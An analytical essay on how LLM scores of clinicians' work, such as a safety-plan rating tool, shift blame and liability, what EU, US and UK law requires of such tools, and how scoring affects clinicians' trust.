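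Operators aren't always blamed when a system fails, and early evidence of how it failed can apparently protect them. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and months of investigation had traced it to the manufacturer's software by the time the accidents became widely known.

Elish writes about public blame. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about legal liability in England and Wales in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They fear that clinicians will absorb liability for AI as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine. A patient who sues a software company has to find and prove a defect in a system that even experts may not be able to interpret. It is usually easier to show that a clinician was negligent. The clinician's employer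 then generally pays, under a rule called vicarious liability, but only after a finding that the clinician was at fault. The clinician could try to recover money from the developer, but would face the same problem of proof, and the developer's contract may rule out such claims.

Lawton and colleagues also describe clinicians as possible "second victims", who can develop depression or post-traumatic stress after an incident. Learning from a mistake can help them recover, but that is difficult if nobody can explain why the AI made it.

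Clinicians share these fears. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study, one psychiatrist imagined a patient's suicide after a doctor had trusted the machine. The psychiatrist concluded, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault." The legal publisher Mondaq reports that Medical Protection, which defends healthcare professionals, has called for law reform. Medical Protection warns that a clinician could face a negligence claim for rejecting sound AI output, or become the liability sink for following bad output.

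None of this shows how often clinicians take the blame for AI. Elish chose well-known accidents, and Lawton and colleagues reason from the incentives of people who sue.

### The case for a responsible clinician

The usual view is that someone must be responsible for a professional judgement. According to *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology*, radiologists are responsible for their interpretations whether or not they rely on AI. This makes sense because a patient needs someone who knows the case and can explain what happened, and a clinician who could use a score as an excuse would have less reason to check it.

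Opinion is divided on who should answer for harm involving AI. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible, while another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. *From Assistance to Autonomy* reports that the public has mostly held physicians responsible, while physicians have more often pointed to developers and institutions.

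The reply is convincing for the decisions a clinician makes herself. She can explain why she kept "I go quiet around my kids" but not why the model gave it a 1, and holding her responsible for that score would not improve the model.

Lawton and colleagues accept that clinicians should keep the final decision. They want tools that leave clinicians real control over it, for example by providing information to discuss with the patient instead of a recommendation. A safety plan tool might include the question "Who is with you when this happens?" and give no score. The clinic would then have no average scores to chart, but the clinician would not have to defend her decision against a score.

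In *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), LaRocco, Tan and colleagues asked 136 US clinicians about a more extreme case, AI that prescribes drugs without a clinician's approval. The clinicians read four scenarios in which a patient came to harm and rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5. They gave health systems, regulators and AI companies more responsibility than physicians or patients. They accepted more responsibility when the AI had referred the case to a clinician.

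LaRocco and colleagues take this as support for showing clinicians the AI's uncertainty and reasoning. But in the scenarios with a referral, the clinician had also agreed with the AI's decision, which may be why respondents held clinicians more responsible. Clinicians also have a stake in how people assign responsibility.

The researchers also propose dividing liability by the source of the uncertainty. If the evidence supports several treatments, the clinician who chooses one would answer for the choice. If the AI was trained on too few similar cases and does not detect this, the developer would answer. For safety plans, a clinician would answer for choosing between two reasonable wordings, and the developer would answer for a low score on a kind of plan the model was not fit to judge. This division is hard to apply because someone has to establish afterwards which kind of uncertainty caused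 the error.

### Sharing the cost

If hospitals were directly liable, an injured patient would not have to prove an individual clinician negligent, but could show that the hospital chose an unsuitable tool, trained its staff badly or employed too few reviewers. This fits the division of duties well, because the hospital controls all three. Lawton and colleagues note that such claims are already possible in England and Wales, but a claim against the clinician is easier to establish. A small clinic may also have little power to inspect a supplier's model or negotiate its contract.

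Another proposal is risk pooling, in which clinicians and developers pay into an insurance scheme that covers harm from AI. It could compensate patients without a long dispute over the software. But if the scheme paid out regardless of who was at fault, it would give nobody a reason to explain or repair an error. Insurers could charge more for tools that make more mistakes, provided they had reliable error rates.

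*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third approach after an experiment in which 199 people in the United States acted as mock jurors. Each participant read two of four stories about harm involving generative AI and divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Thirty-six percent of participants assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated the shift, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user.

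None of the stories took place in a clinic. In a hospital, the user would often be a clinician, and if blame shifted to her, that would fit what Elish describes.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Under this rule, the victim can collect the full compensation from any party at fault. Suppose a patient's loss is $100,000, the developer is 70% at fault and bankrupt, and the hospital is 30% at fault. The patient could collect the full $100,000 from the hospital, instead of only the $30,000 she would get if each party owed just its own share.

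The rule would protect patients, but since it also covers users, a clinician who was 5% at fault could have to pay all the damages. Limiting the rule to organisations would avoid this. A liability rule of this kind would do little to help a clinician whose wrongly low scores led to a bad appraisal but harmed no patient. She depends on her employer's rules about who has to justify using the scores.

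### Mock jurors and the "AI penalty"

Real verdicts on medical AI are scarce, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented lawsuits. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published one such experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people considered two cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality, which in one case was bleeding in the brain. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about an AI system that had examined the same images.

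| What participants learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case |
| --- | --- |
| No AI mentioned | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but participants judged it much more harshly when the AI had been right. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" and thinks it may arise because people expect AI to be perfect. He says disclosing error rates made participants more sympathetic to radiologists.

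A later experiment by the same team, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether a radiologist's way of working affects how people judge a missed finding. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the result.

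This gives clinicians a legal reason to record their own judgement first. But the patient in the story suffered the same brain damage either way, so a hospital could adopt a second reading that protects its staff in court without making patients safer. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce liability if the AI had also missed the bleed.

Other experiments concern treatment decisions. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave US adults a scenario in which a physician consulted an AI about chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. In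 *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with US and German adults in 2023. They also included German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

| Dose given | Did the AI recommend it? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
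| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

For the same dose, every group gave a higher average rating when the AI had recommended it. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the US pattern has held over time, but the AI's support raised US adults' ratings by 1.22 points in 2020 and by only 0.42 in 2023, whichever dose the physician gave. Differences between the two samples may explain part of the drop. Some of the differences in the German ratings are small enough to be due to chance.

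These experiments simplify real trials. Participants judged short written cases, none of which involved a score for a clinician's document. Most malpractice claims also settle before a verdict, although expectations about what a jury would do can affect the settlement.

### Following a score for protection

The experiments describe lawsuits over harm to a patient, so of the four cases they cover only those in which a clinician overrode right advice or followed wrong advice. A clinician who rightly overrides a wrong score prevents the harm, so there is no lawsuit in which a jury could credit her for it.

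Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and she is right about 95 of them. If she overrides all 100 flags, she misses five abnormalities and could face a jury inclined to punish her for disagreeing with the AI. If she follows them all, 95 patients have unnecessary tests, but she is much less likely to be sued. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind the brain-bleed experiments, says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients experience anxiety and undergo further procedures as a result.

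In triage, the same incentive could make nurses reluctant to lower a high urgency score. It could also discourage them from raising a score that is too low, because a nurse who leaves the patient waiting can later cite the score in her defense.

A clinician might replace "I go quiet around my kids" in a safety plan with a phrase from the rubric because a lawyer could one day ask why she ignored a score of 1. That would make the patient's plan worse, even though the file would look better.

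A hospital can weaken this incentive by stating in writing that clinicians may override scores for a clinical reason, and by keeping the tool's known error rates on file. It can also ask clinicians for a short reason in a random sample of cases where they followed the score, because following will always be less work if only overrides require a reason.

### A record of each score

When something goes wrong, people need to know what happened before they can apply the division of duties. LaRocco and colleagues distinguish general documentation of a model's performance from a record of each decision. A report that 45% of the tool's 1s are right doesn't show which version scored a particular entry or what the clinician saw. The table shows a decision record for the disputed warning sign.

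| Item | Entry in the record | What it helps to establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions | The model, prompt and rubric in use that day | Whether an update caused the error |
| Input | "I go quiet around my kids" | Whether the software cut off part of the entry |
| Score and reason shown | 1 out of 2, for lack of detail | What the clinician knew about the score |
| Action | Wording kept | Whether the score affected the patient's plan |
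| Contest | Misapplied criterion, submitted that afternoon | When the clinic learned of the problem |
| Reviewer and time spent | A trained colleague, four minutes, blind score of 2 | Whether anyone examined the entry independently |
| Outcome | Score changed to 2, eleven similar entries re-scored | Whether the clinic corrected the error elsewhere |

The model's written reason belongs in the record only because the clinician read it.

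The record should also cover the clinic's own decisions, including who approved the tool, what error rates they knew about, how many scores were waiting for review that day and how many hours the reviewers had. Otherwise it will mostly document the people at the end of the process.

Elish's account of a fatal accident in 2018 shows the danger. A self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down just before the crash, and news coverage soon focused on her. Two months later, federal investigators reported preliminary findings that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. The driver's behaviour was still relevant, but the public had seen it before learning about the software.

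### When the record becomes evidence against staff

A log of scores could have the same effect. If it shows that a supervisor approved an entry in 38 seconds but not that she had 200 more waiting, it makes her look careless when the problem is that the clinic is understaffed. Long review times are also easy to misread, since a supervisor may leave a plan open for ten minutes while she answers the telephone.

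*Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images. A clinic that likewise keeps a falsely low score on file should attach the correction. Otherwise, someone who finds the score of 1 after a patient's death could mistake it for a warning that the clinician ignored.

Staff who expect managers to search the log for mistakes will protect themselves. They may leave entries open so their reviews look longer, paste in stock reasons, or follow scores they believe are wrong. The log would then be of little use for improving the tool.

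A clinic can reduce this risk by giving managers only combined figures for each team. It would open an individual's record only to settle a contest, investigate harm to a patient or follow up specific evidence that someone had approved entries without reading them. The system should log who looks at these records, and staff should be able to read their own and add comments. The clinic can delete individual review times once it has used them to plan workloads, unless a contest or investigation is open. It shouldn't promise staff that the remaining records will stay confidential, because a court may be able to demand them.

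Keeping no record would protect staff from surveillance, but it would leave them without proof that they had objected to a wrong score or asked for more time. An injured patient would also have no way to find out whether anyone had read the plan.

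## What the law requires

Few laws deal specifically with LLM scores in health care. A score comes under general laws on AI, medical devices, data protection, discrimination or employment. Which of these apply depends mostly on what the developer or the hospital intends the score for, so a clinic that starts using an existing score for a new purpose can take on new legal duties without changing any software.

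### Is the score regulated?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* sets out the two ways a system can qualify. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. It can also serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III. That list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes emergency patient triage and systems that "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of people at work.

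The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include the quality of someone's work in "performance", so a system whose appraisals feed into employees' files is high-risk. A system that helps workers with their tasks is not high-risk if it doesn't push them to produce more and flags possible problems only to the worker. The Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of software that assesses quiz results from voluntary training and shows its feedback only to the employee.

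The European Commission published its draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI on 19 May 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, 2026).

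Involving a clinician doesn't remove a system from the high-risk list. The European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change a system's purpose, and that oversight is required because a system is high-risk. A provider can claim an exemption for minor tasks, such as improving the wording of a finished report, but not if the system profiles people. Under EU data protection law, automated evaluation of someone's performance at work is profiling, so a tool that scores named clinicians for appraisal is unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

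The rules for triage software depend on whether it makes a clinical assessment. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists two systems as high-risk, one that prioritises emergency department patients without making a clinical assessment and a chatbot that judges how urgently people who contact emergency mental health services need help. Software that does assess patients clinically will often be a medical device, in which case it must meet the EU's device rules, which already apply. If the device needs an independent assessment, it also becomes high-risk through the product route.

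Annex III of the EU AI Act has no separate entry for LLMs that score another AI system's output. But the European Commission treats several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. An LLM judge whose scores determine which triage recommendations reach a nurse would therefore share the triage system's high-risk status.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

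| Date | What happens under the amended AI Act |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on certain uses of AI began to apply. |
| 2 August 2026 | Most provisions without a date of their own began to apply. |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for Annex III systems, including staff evaluation and non-device triage. |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. |
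| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply. |

Other systems that were on the market before the rules applied to them are exempt until their design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying LLM might well count as such a change. The European Parliament and Council also want to avoid duplicate requirements for medical devices, so the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product law already gives equal protection.

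One of the early bans could affect the scoring of therapy sessions. Employers may not use AI to infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as the voice, except for medical or safety reasons. Software that rates a therapist's empathy from a sound recording could come close to what this ban covers, but software that reads a typed safety plan does not.

US federal law has no equivalent of Annex III. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, but in 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To be exempt, software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must give its recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them rather than rely mainly on the software.

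The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026 and now tolerates software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. But the FDA doubts that professionals can independently review a recommendation when a decision is urgent, so software that ranks emergency patients will probably still count as a device.

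LLM scores don't easily meet the test of independent review, because a reason the model writes after giving a score isn't the basis for that score. A developer would have a better case if the screen showed the passage and the rubric, and the documentation explained how the tool works and how often it is wrong.

US hospitals that receive federal funds must also comply with 45 CFR 92.210, which prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". The rule covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, whether or not it is a medical device. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. That search could miss an LLM that reads free text. For example, a safety plan has no field for national origin, but its wording can reveal that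 the patient speaks little English. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such an LLM.

In the United Kingdom, too, software is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies regulations from 2002. These put much decision-support software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products. In 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

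Software that isn't a medical device can still come under the NHS's clinical-safety standards in England. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 to the organisations that use them. Each must keep a hazard log and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. For the Safety Plan Fidelity Rater, the log should include undeserved top scores as well as undeserved low ones.

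### Must a human review it?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret or override the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

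Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a human to check every score. The Act requires two people to confirm a match only for remote biometric identification. A hospital could meet Article 14 with a well-designed override button, even if nobody uses it. But Article 26 requires the hospital to give supervisors "support", so a supervisor who has 16 hours to do 32 hours of review could argue that her employer hasn't given her enough, though the Act sets no minimum time per score.

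Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter and already applies. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

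Under the CJEU's 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), usually called the SCHUFA case, an organisation cannot always avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sends it to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked for details of her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

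The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) traces this result to two arguments. First, according to the German court that referred the case, a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Second, if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would lose her right to information about the logic behind the score. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

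The ruling concerned a probability, which a safety plan score is not, but the court interpreted "decision" broadly, and its reasoning fits other scores that largely determine what happens to someone. Suppose a triage nurse confirms the model's level for 498 of 500 patients. The hospital would struggle to show that she doesn't draw strongly on the score, even if the model is usually right. It would need evidence that she examined the patients and had the authority and time to disagree.

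In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The proposed text would list the cases in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments of July 2026, which left the GDPR unchanged. Until Parliament and the Council adopt a new text, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply.

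The UK has already changed its version. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations now have more freedom to make such decisions, but strict limits remain on those that rely on health data. To judge whether human involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. UK courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

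In the United States, the clearest duties to review AI output come from the states, and they cover particular kinds of decision.

| State rule | What a human must do |
| --- | --- |
| Illinois, AI in therapy (2025) | A licensed professional must review and approve any therapeutic recommendation or treatment plan that AI generates. |
| Texas, AI in diagnosis (2025) | A practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates. |
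| California, health insurance (2025) | A physician or other qualified professional, not software alone, must decide to deny care as medically unnecessary. |

The Illinois law also forbids therapists from letting AI detect emotions or mental states. A tool that only rates how specific a warning sign is seems to comply. But GPT-4's sample reason for the safety plan rater focused on how severe the patient's symptoms were, which shows how easily a model could break this rule.

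California's privacy regulator has written the most detailed definition of human involvement. Its rules on automated decisions, such as those about pay and promotion, took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already automate such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who only sees a dashboard of average scores would not count. The rules cover only for-profit businesses above a certain size, so they don't apply to the many hospitals that are public or non-profit.

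### Can the person scored contest it?

The right to contest a decision often applies only when a human had little or no part in it. Where the GDPR allows a solely automated decision on the basis of a contract or consent, Article 22 entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. UK law has similar safeguards. A manager's genuine review of a score can therefore remove the clinician's statutory right to contest the decision, even if the review was poor. The clinic's own procedure has to give clinicians a way to contest such decisions.

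People also have a right to an explanation of a solely automated decision. The CJEU explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), after a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

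An LLM's written reason for a score probably wouldn't satisfy this standard by itself. The clinic could explain what it knows of the procedure, including the text it sent to the model, the prompt, the rubric and any threshold that triggered a consequence. A statement such as "this entry would have scored 2 if it had named a feeling" is also useful, but only if someone has checked that it is true.

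Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. A person has this right when an organisation bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision significantly affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, it applies even if a human made the decision. The organisation has to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 doesn't oblige it to reconsider.

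It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet, so a clinician or patient can't count on this right until a court settles the point. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the European Parliament and Council did not postpone that part of the Act. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define high-risk systems under Annex III don't apply until December 2027. Systems that were on the market before then may also be covered by the exemption for older designs.

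Article 86 may also not cover many triage patients. It applies to systems listed in Annex III, whereas triage software that is a medical device usually counts as high-risk under the rules for regulated products. Two patients could then wait equally long because of a wrong score, but only the one whose hospital used software that is not a medical device would clearly be entitled to an explanation.

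Some older data protection rights apply whether or not automation is involved. In *Nowak* (C-434/16), decided in 2017, the CJEU held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a score for a named clinician's work is her personal data, so she can ask for a copy and have inaccuracies corrected. The court's examples of inaccuracy included lost pages that left a candidate's answers incomplete, which is very similar to a safety plan entry that the software cut in half.

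The right to correction is weaker when a clinician disputes the judgement behind a score. The clinic could reply that its file accurately records the model's score of 1, even if a trained rater would have given a 2. The clinician could answer that the clinic uses the score to measure her work, and that a 1 is wrong for that purpose. Marking the score as disputed and attaching the rater's score would avoid most of this argument.

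Similarly, US federal health privacy rules let a patient ask a provider to amend information used to make decisions about her. If the provider refuses because it considers the information accurate and complete, she can have a statement of disagreement added to her record. This could help a patient whose record contains a misleading score. The rules don't give the same right to the clinician who wrote the plan.

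### The safety plan rater, from private feedback to appraisal

Suppose a clinic first shows scores only to the clinician who wrote the plan, then a year later starts using her average score to decide on training and pay. The law treats these two uses very differently, even though the software is the same.

| | Private feedback | Staff appraisal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Probably not high-risk under the draft guidelines; the clinic must still support staff in learning about AI | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027; GDPR Article 22 already applies if the score largely determines the outcome |
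| United States | Probably not a medical device; 45 CFR 92.210 protects patients if the feedback supports decisions about their care | Employment discrimination law, state rules on AI at work, and any contract or union agreement |
| United Kingdom | Probably not a medical device; in England, NHS clinical-safety standards if the tool forms part of a health IT system | Rules on automated decisions if no human is meaningfully involved; ordinary employment law in every case |

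These answers for private feedback hold only if the tool does no more than it claims. If the developer advertised a low score as a sign of suicide risk, the tool would start to look like a medical device in all three places.

The European Commission's draft guidelines also conflict with good review practice. They exempt a supportive tool only if it flags problems to the worker and not to "any other person within the employer organisation". Because the tool gives so many scores that are wrongly low, a clinic should have a trained colleague check low scores before the clinician sees them. Read literally, the guidelines would stop exempting the tool if the clinic added this check, but would still exempt it without one. Removing names before review and keeping the results from managers would help the clinic argue that it is checking the tool rather than evaluating the clinician. The Commission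 could resolve the conflict by explicitly exempting such checks in the final guidelines.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's legal duties. If the clinic moved to using the tool for staff appraisal, it would have to manage the tool's risks, document its design and accuracy, and assess whether it complies with the Act, once the high-risk rules apply. A small clinic could hardly do this for someone else's LLM. It would also have to inform the affected staff and their representatives before using the tool.

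The GDPR could cause difficulties sooner. Suppose the clinic withholds a pay rise from anyone whose warning-signs scores average below 1.5, and the manager approves the list without reading any plans. The score then largely determines a decision that has a significant effect on the clinician. The clinic would need one of the exceptions to Article 22, and consent is a poor basis because an employee can't easily refuse her employer. The plans also contain patients' health data, so the stricter conditions for such data arguably apply even though the decision is about a clinician.

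If the manager instead reads a fair sample of the plans, hears the clinician's explanation and can ignore the average, Article 22 probably doesn't apply.

In the United States, 45 CFR 92.210 does not protect the clinician, because the regulations it belongs to exclude employment practices. She could sue if the scores disadvantaged staff of a particular race or sex, for example, but not merely because they were wrong. Since January 2026, Illinois has also required employers to tell employees when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline or selection for training, so a clinic there would have to notify staff if it used low scores to send them on a course. California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated employment decisions and require employers to keep the related records for four years. State law changes quickly, so a clinic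 should check the current statutes before it attaches consequences to a score.

Where a US clinic stores the scores can affect a later lawsuit. Most states protect the records of peer review, in which clinicians assess one another's work, from use in malpractice cases. Federal law gives similar protection to some information that providers collect for reporting to patient safety organisations. Neither protection normally covers the patient's medical record. A score is therefore more likely to reach a jury if it is stored in the plan itself than if it is stored in a properly organised quality programme.

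In the UK, the clinician could ask for human intervention and contest the pay decision if nobody was meaningfully involved in making it. If a manager was meaningfully involved, the clinician would have to rely on her contract, the employer's grievance procedure and general employment law. If she had worked there long enough to claim unfair dismissal, an employer that dismissed her largely because of the scores would have to show a tribunal that it had acted reasonably. Its case would be weak if it knew how often the tool's low scores were wrong and had never checked hers against the plans.

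## Does oversight build or erode trust?

Even if a clinic meets every legal duty, its clinicians may ignore or resent the scores, and its patients may dislike the idea of them. Supporters of human oversight hope it will prevent these reactions. The findings are mixed, partly because researchers measure four different things that people loosely call trust.

| Measure | What researchers record | Example for a safety plan score |
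| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated trust | What people say about a tool, or about someone who uses it | The clinician says she finds the scores reliable. |
| Actual reliance | Whether people use the tool or follow its output | She rewrites an entry because it got a 1. |
| Calibrated trust | Whether people rely on the tool where it is right and not where it is wrong | She rewrites the entries that deserved a 1 and keeps the ones that didn't. |
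| Perceived fairness | Whether people think the procedure treats them fairly | She thinks the clinic gave her a real chance to dispute the score. |

These measures can move in opposite directions. About 51% of the Safety Plan Fidelity Rater's low scores for warning signs are right. Suppose clinicians at first accept 80% of all low scores, whether right or wrong. The clinic then brings in reviewers and publishes their corrections, after which clinicians accept 70% of the right low scores and 30% of the false ones. Overall acceptance falls to

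0.51 × 70% + 0.49 × 30% ≈ 50%

The clinicians would probably report less trust in a survey, and the software's logs would show them relying on the scores less, but they can now tell right scores from wrong ones to some extent. A fall in trust is harmful only if people stop trusting scores that are right, and researchers can't find that out without checking which scores were right.

### Clinicians who are scored

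Counsellors who tried CORE-MI, software that rates sessions of motivational interviewing, mostly liked it. In *It's hard to argue with a computer* (Hirsch, Soma and Merced, 2018), 10 novices and 11 experienced counsellors each conducted a mock session, received the software's ratings and discussed them with the researchers. All 21 thought the ratings could be useful for feedback and supervision, and the ratings led 18 of them to reflect on their technique. Hirsch said the therapists expressed a high degree of trust in the model, according to Northeastern University's *How good is your therapist?* The 2018 paper's title comes from a participant's remark, which could express either confidence in the software or resignation.

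These interviews measured stated trust. Novices seemed willing to accept the ratings because they considered them objective, while experienced counsellors were more likely to question a rating that didn't match their own impression of the session. The interviews can't show whose trust better matched the ratings' accuracy. Northeastern University puts the software's accuracy at about 90% compared with a human expert, so a novice who accepted every rating would usually be right. An experienced counsellor who rejects a low rating may have found an error, or she may think too highly of her own session. To find out which, someone would have to compare the disputed ratings with an expert's.

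The counsellors also had little to lose, because they were rated on a mock session in a research study. Even so, four worried that employers could misuse the tool.

An August 2026 poll of 202 US nurses suggests what can happen when employers do use such data. The market-research company Black Book Research ran the poll, and TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports the results.

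| What nurses reported | Share |
| --- | --- |
| They feel watched or tracked by at least one AI system | 65% |
| Managers treat AI output as objective even when it lacks context | 56% |
| They have changed the timing of their notes or the order of care to avoid negative flags | 52% |
| Their employer uses AI-derived data for performance reviews or coaching | 51% |
| They use workarounds to reduce alerts | 49% |
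| They feel safe overriding AI | 38% |
| They are less willing to report a near miss | 33% |

A near miss is an error that could have harmed a patient but didn't. Hospitals depend on staff to report these voluntarily, so the last figure is the most worrying for patients. If nurses don't report near misses because they feel watched, a scoring system meant to improve care could hide the errors a hospital most needs to know about.

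But this is a small market-research poll, and it can't show that scoring caused any of these reactions. Even if the 202 nurses were a random sample, a figure near 50% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The nurses were also describing many kinds of AI, including risk alerts, staffing software and note-writing tools, so the figures aren't specific to LLM scores. The poll had no comparison group of nurses whose employers collect the same data but don't use it in appraisals. Nurses who already distrust their managers may be more likely both to feel watched and to keep quiet about near misses.

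The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, describes a similar situation in *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), published in November. It opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of several real ones. She has to work a shift she asked not to work because she can't find anyone who can override the scheduling software. During the shift she corrects AI-written summaries and answers alerts from a remote nurse whose name she never learns.

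Wells and Park compiled their inventory of AI tools from focus groups with nurses and from industry and news sources, and refined it with feedback from a workshop. They examined three tools in depth, one each for scheduling, patient monitoring and charting. They argue that hospitals are introducing AI in a "rapid, haphazard, and seemingly covert" way, and that nurses often have no guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. Their method is good for finding problems that a technical test would miss, such as an override that exists only on paper, but it can't show how common those problems are. Readers could easily overestimate their frequency, because all of them happen to Susan, a composite character, in one night.

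The difference between the counsellors and the nurses may have more to do with the consequences of the scores than with their accuracy. The counsellors received ratings they could learn from, while about half of the nurses said AI-derived data fed into reviews or coaching. That explanation fits both groups' concerns, but the studies also covered different professions, took place eight years apart, and differed in how much publicity AI was getting nationally. No one in this research randomly assigned clinicians to private or managerial use of the same scores.

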